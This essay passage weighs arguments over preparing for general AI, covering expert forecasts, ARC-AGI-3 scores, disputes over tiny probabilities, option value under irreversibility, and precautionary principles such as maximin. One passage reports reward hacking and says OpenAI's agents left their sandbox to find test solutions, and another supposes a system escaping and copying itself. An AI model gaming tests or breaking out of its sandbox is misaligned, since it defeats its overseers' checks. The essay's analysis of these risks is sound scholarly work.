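Experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Capability skeptics often cite early predictions like his, with good reason. More recent experts have been more cautious. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. The latest AI Impacts date, 2042, falls within that range.

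Over the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave general AI a 50 percent chance of arriving went from 45 years away to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers might have been too slow to see what was coming, or they might have overreacted to a striking product. We can't tell which from the dates alone, because general AI has not arrived, but we can tell from forecasts of smaller achievements.

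Mathematics is an early test of these forecasts. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Three years later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. If even a few of the manuscripts are good enough for a top journal, the 22-year forecast was nearly two decades too long.

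The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This should make a skeptic less confident that the field's enthusiasm has biased its forecasts upwards, but it doesn't show that forecasts for general AI are too slow by the same amount. A proof is either valid or not, which makes it easy to check whether a model has succeeded during training. Much of the work people do has no such test, so researchers could underestimate progress in mathematics and still overestimate how soon AI will be able to run a company.

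### ARC-AGI as a test of skeptical predictions

A benchmark that skeptics helped inspire is a fairer test of their views than one chosen by AI companies. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 because he thought existing tests rewarded memorised skill rather than general reasoning. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles fairly easy, but early language models failed nearly all of them. By 2026 the best models scored about 98 percent.

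The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. It puts the player into unfamiliar interactive environments, like small video games, without explaining the rules or the goal. This tests something close to the efficient learning that fergusq thought language models lacked. People can solve all of the environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best leading model at release scored 0.5 percent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

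How far these results should move a skeptic depends on what she had predicted. Suppose the skeptic who was 90 percent sure of her argument thought in March that, if it was sound, a model had a 5 percent chance of scoring above 60 percent within six months, and if it was unsound, a 30 percent chance. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in light of evidence, reduces her confidence in the argument from 90 percent to

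(90% × 5%) ÷ (90% × 5% + 10% × 30%) = 60%.

If she still puts the chance of general AI at 20 percent when the argument fails, her p rises from 2 percent to 8 percent. A skeptic whose argument implied nothing about the games has no reason to change her mind, but she also couldn't have counted the 0.5 percent in March as support.

A test like this can show that a system lacks an ability, but a high score doesn't rule out gaps that the test doesn't measure. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is general AI. Each environment has a definite goal that the player can reach in a short time, while an accountant has to keep track of a company for years and may have to work out what the company wants. Developers also know what kind of test to expect and can train their models on similar games, even though the foundation keeps its official test environments from them.

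The two scores differ because of the software around the model, not the model itself, which raises another doubt. Marcus, who thinks neural networks need help from explicit rules, might take this as partial support for his view. But the asymmetric-stakes argument counts general AI built by any method, so if combining a neural network with ordinary software succeeded, it would confirm his view of deep learning and still raise p.

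### Thorstad's challenge to "at least 1 percent"

Some defenders of preparation think a skeptic needs to concede only a small chance of catastrophe. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, applies the idea of model uncertainty to whole views of the future. Suppose a skeptic has 99 percent credence in a model on which AI will kill 1,000 people, and 1 percent in a model on which it will kill all 8.2 billion. The expected loss is about 82 million lives, and doubling the 1,000 barely changes that figure. To show that the expected stakes are low, the skeptic must therefore show that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely, not just that another model is more plausible. Chappell allows an exception when a possibility with the opposite stakes cancels out the high-stakes one.

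Chappell describes himself as agnostic about existential risk. He spreads his credence over several ways of estimating it, such as extrapolating from humanity's survival so far, deferring to experts on each danger, and judging the arguments himself. Some of these methods give high numbers, and he doesn't feel able to rule them out. He thinks any estimate from about 0.1 to 5 percent is reasonable for the total risk this century, and he leans towards 1 percent. He admits he made up these figures and couldn't defend them in detail.

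A mixture of models is only as good as the weights assigned to them. One of Chappell's critics imagines asking seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. It falls with the second power, but suppose 20 percent of the children choose the twentieth power and another 20 percent the two-hundredth. Averaging all the answers gives roughly the forty-fifth power, which is absurd. The children's guesses deserve almost no weight, even if including them feels humble.

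Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, argues more broadly against this kind of reasoning. Thorstad is a philosopher and a critic of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. He complains that when he points out that a claim is implausible and has little evidence behind it, longtermists often reply that it surely deserves at least a small probability, such as 1 percent, and that this is enough.

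Thorstad argues that most strong claims about the future deserve a probability far below 1 percent, because they have countless rivals and cannot all be true. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In another invented future, a dictator tortures every living being. Either future would be terrible enough to dominate an expected-value calculation if it had a 1 percent chance. Thorstad's solution is to argue about how plausible each claim is, rather than to invent kind dictators to balance the cruel ones.

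Thorstad's chief example is the "time of perils" hypothesis. In the versions behind the largest estimates of value, existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century, but will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and stay low for a million years or more. Longtermists need something like this because humanity has a vast future to lose only if it can become safe for a very long time. Thorstad sees no reason to assume that these claims have anywhere near a 1 percent chance of all being true. He also thinks that longtermists assume a probability of "at least 1 percent" too often, for the size of the future, the time of perils, and moral theory, and that each use divides the value of their proposals by a hundred.

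In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell objected that he had been making a point about how expected value works, not trying to prove that the time of perils hypothesis has a 1 percent chance of being true. Thorstad had argued in an earlier paper that the hypothesis was probably false and that the arguments for it were inconclusive. Chappell argued that neither claim was enough to dismiss it. He agreed that people may give extremely low credences to claims that deserve them, but he found the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols.

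Chappell is right that showing the skeptics are probably correct does not show that the expected loss is small, and this applies directly to general AI. But his reply offers no evidence that the chance of general AI is 1 percent, so a skeptic who thinks it is one in a million can accept his whole argument. Thorstad is right that someone has to argue for the probability.

People have much better evidence for a meaningful chance of general AI than for the time of carols. Nobody is trying to bring about endless carols, but well-funded companies are trying to build general AI. Many researchers expect them to succeed, and models already do things that experts recently thought were decades away. The argument also doesn't depend on the time of perils. In the illustrative calculation, L includes only people alive now, whose lives would be worth saving even if humanity were certain to die out a few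 centuries later. Thorstad's objections to claims about the next million years therefore don't affect that calculation, although he also doubts that AI poses a large near-term risk that people can easily reduce.

His warning about repetition does apply. A defender of preparation might give no evidence for p, q or r and say only that each must be at least 1 percent. At 1 percent each, their product is one in a million, and the expected benefit of the illustrative programme is $8.2 billion, less than a tenth of its $100 billion cost. Surveys and benchmarks can support a higher p, but they provide little evidence about whether general AI would cause a catastrophe and even less about whether safety research would prevent one.

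From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* goes further and rejects the habit of giving unprecedented disasters a probability of at least 1 percent. The chance of a fair coin landing heads twenty times in a row is below one in a million, and the essay claims that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. It adds that earlier industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns. The coin example is a good reason not to set an automatic minimum, but coin tosses are independent, while one advance in AI can make the next more likely. Diminishing returns would prevent general AI only if they began before AI reached human level.

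### Whether the estimates are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing government policy on any of these numbers. Their main target is the probability of extinction, which corresponds to p × q and was 1 in 400 in the illustrative calculation. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the average was about 18 percent.

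Individual estimates are often higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

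Some alarming figures are about much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But the examples of "catastrophic" outcomes included a financial loss of $100 billion, which would not threaten humanity's survival.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in three ways. She can count similar events, as car insurers do, but no past event is enough like extinction by AI. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Otherwise she has to rely on her judgement, and forecasters' judgements vary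 widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 3 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust their estimate of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1 percent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI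 risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make such forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less dismissive of forecasts about AI capabilities, which bear on p. Such forecasts concern more common events, and people can check them sooner. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they accepted this forecast as a claim about general AI, they would want managing that AI safely to be a global priority. They reject it because Metaculus defined parity by performance in exams, which reveals little about how well AI can do most jobs. Their objection is therefore much stronger against estimates of q than against estimates of p.

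Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vague one. Numbers also let people test whether their beliefs are consistent, as her own example unintentionally shows. She imagines a skeptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but at one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. He gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. But 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so by his own estimates the original figure was at least ten times too low. Nobody would have noticed the contradiction if he had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

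Hickman also points out that forecasters can be useful without a clear set of past cases. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its forecasters put the chance at 34 percent four days later and at 70 percent by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. So judgement can be informative about a war a few weeks away, but general AI may be decades away, and forecasters have far less to learn from.

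Doing nothing is also a choice, as Price notes. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to fund safety research, and if it ignores the risk when deciding, it in effect treats the risk as zero. Chappell makes the same point about charitable giving in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*. One commenter suggested a third option, suspending judgement about the consequences and deciding for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position, holding that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were negligible.

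Deciding whether to prepare also takes less precision than forecasting the risk. The illustrative $100 billion programme breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 820, or 0.12 percent. Leaving aside differences in dates and definitions, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a higher probability than that, as did at least three quarters of the AI experts. Although they disagreed widely about the risk, their estimates would mostly have justified the programme, provided that it would remove 1 percent of the danger.

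A measure that also removed 1 percent of the risk but cost $1 trillion would break even if the risk were 1.2 percent. The median AI expert would support it, and at least three quarters of the superforecasters would not. A government would have to decide whose guesses to trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor show that neither group has a track record that could settle the question. One of their readers replied that, given the same uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would increase existential risk. That weakens their case against restriction, but it doesn't provide the evidence that supporters of restriction would need.

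## Irreversible outcomes and the choice between acting now and waiting

A government that cannot tell whose guesses about AI to trust might decide to wait until it knows more. Much depends on whether it delays letting companies build general AI or delays funding preparation. People call either course prudent.

Irreversibility is one reason L is so large in the formula. It also removes the chance to learn from a mistake and correct it, which matters even when two possible losses are the same size. Suppose two technologies each have a 5 percent chance of being harmful, and a harmful one would do 10 units of damage a year for ten years, or 100 in all. If people would notice the harm from the first technology after a year and withdraw it, its expected loss is only 5% × 10 = 0.5 units, compared with 5% × 100 = 5 units for the second, which they cannot withdraw.

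After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA redesigned the booster joints and flew the shuttle again in 1988. Human extinction would leave nobody to make such corrections, so people would have to learn how to prevent it in advance.

### Option value in a two-period example

Economists first analysed this choice in nature conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner deciding whether to irreversibly develop a piece of wilderness. Expecting to learn more about the consequences gives her a stronger reason to postpone development. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The argument holds even if the planner is not averse to risk, because being able to choose after she learns more improves her outcome on average.

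Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher's version is usually called "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Suppose a company can release a powerful AI system now or in a year's time. There is a 5 percent chance that releasing it would cause an irreversible loss of 100. Otherwise the system is safe, and valuable enough that the company should release it at some point. Waiting a year costs 2 in lost benefits. Whether the company should wait depends on what it can learn during the year:

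| What a year's testing reveals | Expected cost of releasing now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system is dangerous, with certainty | 5 | 2 |
| The danger, in 40% of dangerous systems | 5 | 2 + (60% × 5) = 5 |
| Nothing, because only release reveals the truth | 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 |

A pause has no option value unless someone tests the system during it. If the tests are perfect, the company should wait, because it pays 2 to avoid an expected loss of 5. If it can learn whether the system is dangerous only by releasing it, it should release it at once, because it would otherwise pay for the delay and then run the same risk. If the tests are informative but imperfect, they must catch at least 40 percent of dangerous systems to justify the delay, and more than that if they also raise false alarms about safe ones.

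Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the probability of disaster, which must be above 2 percent if the tests are perfect. A skeptic who puts it at 1 percent could accept all of Arrow and Fisher's results and still tell the company to release the system today.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing option value with the net benefit of waiting. In the example, waiting costs 7 without learning and 2 with perfect learning, so the option value is 5. Releasing the system now costs 5, so the net benefit of waiting is only 3. If a year's delay cost 6, the option value would still be 5, but the company would lose 1 by waiting. The net benefit of waiting can therefore be negative, even though option value never is in Arrow and Fisher's model. Arrow and Fisher also said people should sometimes take irreversible actions.

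### Limits of the result

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can supply. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone bulldozing the plants' habitat. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental questions were like the plant example, and that it also matters how much development is needed to get an answer.

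Researchers can test a finished system for dangerous knowledge before its release, but they cannot test a general AI that nobody has built. Even a test can do damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A limited release can reduce the expected loss when harm grows with the number of users. Suppose releasing the system to a tenth of its users showed whether it was dangerous and did a tenth of the damage. The expected loss would be 2.5 (0.5 from the damage and 2 from the year's delay), half that of a full release. This would not work for a system that could escape and copy itself, since a single copy might be enough to do the full damage.

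The result also does not hold for every irreversible choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed that the prospect of more information counts against an irreversible choice when the choice is all or nothing, and against paving over farmland for highways even when a planner can decide how much to pave. But Epstein found no general rule for a firm that buys machines it cannot return before it knows the price of its product. The prospect of learning the price before it hires workers may lead the firm to buy more machines, because it can staff them all if the price is high and leave some idle if it is low. A government might likewise build more data centres now because it expects to learn later which uses of AI are worth having.

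Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that Arrow and Fisher's result holds much more widely than Epstein suggested, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. One exception, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, arises when people are very reluctant to consume less in one year to consume more in another. Releasing a general AI that nobody could recall is close to the all-or-nothing case, where there is little dispute about Arrow and Fisher's result. Epstein's doubts apply more to how fast to expand AI, which is a matter of degree.

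Precautions can be irreversible too, because people cannot always get their money back, and this supports capability skeptics. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the conflict for pollution. Society has a reason to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, and a reason to spend less today on pollution controls that could turn out to be a waste. The same applies to AI. Suppose preparation costs 2, and next year everyone will learn whether a danger with a 5 percent probability is real. If there would still be time to prepare, society should wait, because it would then have only a 5 percent chance of paying 2, an expected cost of 0.1.

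How much this counts against preparation depends on what the money buys. A specialist facility for containing general AI might have no other use. Much of the money spent training people to test AI systems would not be wasted even if the skeptics were right, because those people can test the systems that companies sell today. Restriction can also do irreversible harm, since lifting a ban does not help a patient who died while it delayed a cure.

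### Economic models of AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to technologies such as AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's power. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming, and this confidence grows at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

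In their example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent. They doubled the roughly 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe that they took from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, to allow for less extreme misuse. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. It leaves half the sectors that have adopted the technology unable to stop using it, and costs each of them between one and five times its output. Under Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability from 20 percent to 8.4 percent, and 40 years lower it to 3.3 percent. The economy should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60.

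A more productive technology should spread more slowly if the damage in a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. One reason is that it would do more damage if it went wrong. Another is that most of its benefits lie in the future, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of them. If the potential damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

These long delays depend heavily on the 20 percent figure. The earlier illustrative calculation put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 400. If we use that figure in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula instead and change nothing else, the time to full adoption falls from about 40 years to about three in one case, and from almost 60 years to less than six in the other. A capability skeptic could therefore accept their model and still favour rapid adoption, unless she expects great harm from systems that fall short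 of general AI.

The model is also about using a technology rather than inventing one, so it does not imply that anyone should stop research. Acemoglu and Lensman note that their way of subtracting damage from output may not suit existential risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. But they find that private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because the firms bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most vulnerable sectors until the risk has fallen.

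Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that society learns about harms simply by waiting, and supposes instead that harms appear only when people use AI. For example, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − (30% × 4) = −0.2. But that period reveals whether AI is harmful, and there is a 70 percent chance that it is not and society can gain another 1 in the second period. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so society should adopt AI to learn about it.

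If society could not abandon AI after the first period, the same bet would be worth −0.2 in each of two periods, or −0.4 in total, and society should refuse it. Gans agrees that irreversibility restores a reason for caution, though he finds that partial adoption can still be best. He is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which are hard to assess in a laboratory. In a June 2024 article for Business & Finance, he proposed small-scale experiments as an alternative to a pause. His argument is much weaker for an existential catastrophe, because there would be no second period in which to use what society learned in the first.

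*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns some things about a technology as time passes and others as companies expand it, but the expansion is irreversible. The regulator does not know what the companies know or how much they care about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives her a better worst-case outcome than an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that she revises as evidence comes in. Companies may expand more slowly than the cap allows, and if they do so because they expect bad news, society benefits from their caution too. The proof supports this form of restriction but does not determine how high the cap should be. To set it, the regulator needs the same uncertain probabilities as everyone else.

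The regulator also needs someone to use the time for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose AI can already do all software engineering and, if not delayed, would outperform top experts at almost all cognitive work 18 months later. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent, and to delay progress by no more than 12 months so that a rival does not overtake the laboratory. Safety research must therefore make the final system about 57 times less dangerous within 30 months. On Gan's main assumptions, that takes at least 17 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

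Gan's figures, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and most skeptics would reject them. His distinction between two sources of danger is still useful. While it lasts, a pause prevents the danger that comes from building a stronger system, but the danger from using the present system continues every month. A pause is therefore worth having only if the research done during it is productive enough.

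### Whether it is too early to start

Some critics think safety research cannot be productive yet. Andrew Ng, a leading deep-learning researcher, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Fergusq similarly complained that safety researchers have nothing to study. He added that lawmakers have the same problem because they do not know what kind of technology to regulate, so they could only ban AI research in general.

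Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that when to start worrying about a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would suggest waiting 45 years before doing anything about it. Russell also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, and that trying to build general AI is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

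Unlike the asteroid, general AI has no known arrival date, and Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, thinks this makes an early start more important. He points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to establish, and nobody can be sure that general AI is not close. He says that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away.

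The European Union's AI Act supports both Bengio and fergusq. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. ChatGPT's release in between led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. Waiting for ChatGPT before starting would have delayed the work by more than a year, but starting early did not produce the right rules the first time.

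The illustrative $100 billion programme can show what a late start costs. Suppose the 5 percent chance of general AI is spread evenly over twenty years, or 0.25 percent a year. Starting the programme a year later leaves people without its protection for one more year, at an expected cost of

0.25% × 5% × 1% × $8,200 trillion ≈ $10 billion.

At an interest rate of 4 percent, postponing $100 billion of spending for a year saves about $4 billion. On these figures, starting now is better, though waiting would be better if p were below about 2 percent.

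That calculation assumes that research done today is as useful as research done later. Work from before 2020 offers some evidence on this. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human judgements. People chose the better of two short video clips, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. The researchers wanted a safer alternative to writing down a goal by hand, since a system may meet a goal as written without doing what was intended. They developed the method on simulated robots and video games, before large language models existed, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

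This success also gives some support to Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's worry that safety work helps developers build more powerful systems. Training on human judgements made chatbots better behaved, but it also made them much more useful, and ChatGPT's popularity drew a great deal of money into AI.

Other early work identified problems without solving them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's agents did something similar ten years later when they left their sandbox to look for solutions to the test. Researchers already had a name for the behaviour and a reason to look for it because of the paper, but it did not prevent the attack.

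Some of the most theoretical work has been less useful so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, spent years on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. In 2017 it began a new, mostly private research programme, which it announced in December 2020 had largely failed. Methods for penalising an AI's side effects, which researchers tested in simple grid worlds, have had little visible influence on how companies train language models.

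These few examples show that r was not zero for all early research, though they are too few to give a success rate. Fergusq is right that nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist, but Christiano's team could study a weakness that existing systems already had and later ones were likely to share. The institute's theorists had less to test their ideas on, so they were less likely to find out early that they were wrong.

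Useful research may be worth postponing if it would achieve more later. Gan allows for this in his model because stronger AI systems may give researchers better things to study and better tools. In the illustrative programme, the expected benefit is $205 billion, so if a year's wait made the research just over 3 percent more effective, the gain would outweigh the $6 billion net cost of starting late. Safety research could easily improve faster than that. But some of the improvement comes from earlier research and from people who have already spent years in the field, and that part would not happen if everyone waited.

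A government could start different kinds of preparation at different times. Training researchers and setting up an agency with the authority to inspect AI systems take years, and neither requires knowing how general AI will work. Detailed tests for a particular design can wait until that design exists, provided the people who will write them are already at work.

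## Precaution when the odds are unknown

A government deciding when to start each kind of preparation still needs probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a trustworthy one for extinction by AI. Precautionary principles are a family of rules for acting without a trustworthy probability. They call for protective action before anyone has proved a harm, and much of their appeal comes from cases in which regulators waited for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

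In decision theory, a person faces "risk" if she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and "uncertainty" if she knows only the possible outcomes. The householder with the smoke alarm faced risk, whereas society's position with general AI is closer to uncertainty.

When people treat all outcomes as equally likely, the probability of catastrophe depends on how they list the outcomes. Someone who lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gets a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, while someone who splits the second outcome into "great benefits" and "little change" gets 33 percent, though neither has learned anything about AI. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating unknown odds as if they were the known odds of a casino.

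### Weak and strong versions

The philosopher Neil Manson, who has also compared arguments from catastrophe with Pascal's wager, finds three parts in every precautionary principle: the damage that triggers it, the evidence it requires, and the remedy it prescribes. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It is much weaker than two others that people often cite:

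| Version | Damage | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponent bear the burden of proof |
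| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |

If Principle 15 covered AI, a government could not refuse to fund safety tests merely because nobody had proved that general AI would be dangerous. It could still refuse because it thought the tests would achieve nothing or cost too much for what they achieved.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak versions like this one sensible but trivial, since he thinks everyone already follows them. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the precautionary principle, replies that weak versions restrict how governments may make decisions. If a government insists on a cost-benefit analysis and then does nothing because it lacks the probabilities to carry one out, it has used uncertainty as a reason for inaction.

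### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a more definite rule and needs no probabilities. Under maximin, a person should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. She should take the first, because 6 is better than 5. That choice would be absurd if she knew that the 15 was 99 percent likely.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, therefore limits maximin to certain situations. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he proposed four conditions in 2006, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

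- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) write in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that philosophers increasingly defend a precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes, and they cite Gardiner's paper as a seminal statement of it.

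AI arguably meets the condition about probabilities, because forecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ so widely. But a skeptic who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who is sure of doom both think they know roughly what the probability is. Not everyone who accepts the condition draws Gardiner's conclusion, either. Narayanan and Kapoor think unreliable odds are a reason for the state not to restrict people.

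Extinction is plainly unacceptable. Capability skeptics are most likely to dispute whether it is realistic, and much of the legal argument below depends on the same question.

The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they would forgo. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year ban would allow 60 million preventable deaths. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes Gardiner's condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Extinction may be one of them, but a person with a fatal disease would die even if extinction were avoided, so she could reasonably reject a guaranteed minimum that left her without a cure.

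Preparation meets this condition much more easily than a ban does. The illustrative $100 billion programme would cost about $12 for each person alive, spread over ten years, and it would not stop anyone from developing medicines. But it would remove only 1 percent of the risk, and maximin is a poor argument for a measure that might fail. Give extinction a value of −1,000 and the cost of preparation a value of −1:

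| | Danger is real, preparation works | No danger | Danger is real, preparation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | −1 | −1 | −1,001 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Strictly following maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would mean doing nothing. The worst outcome of preparing is that everyone dies anyway after paying for the preparation, which is slightly worse than dying without paying. Hansson reached the same result with the example of a dying lake that a chemical treatment might save. The treatment would harm animals that drank the water, and the lake might die anyway, so maximin is a reason to leave it untreated.

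There are two ways to avoid this result. If money has no value to the dead, the worst outcomes are equal, and people could break the tie by comparing the next-worst ones, which favours preparation. They could also use minimax regret, a rule that compares each outcome with the best they could have achieved in the same circumstances. The most they could regret is wasting 1 if they prepare and losing 999 if they do nothing. But minimax regret ignores probability, so it would justify spending almost any amount on a programme that had any chance of working.

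A similar problem affects Catriona McKinnon's argument about climate change, which resembles the asymmetric-stakes argument but uses no probabilities. She compares "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people take precautions they turn out not to need, with "Methane Nightmare", in which they take none and the Earth becomes barely habitable. She thinks the second would be so much more unjust, especially to future generations, that people must take the precautions. Her argument assumes that the worst result of taking precautions is wasted money, which is true only if the precautions would prevent the nightmare.

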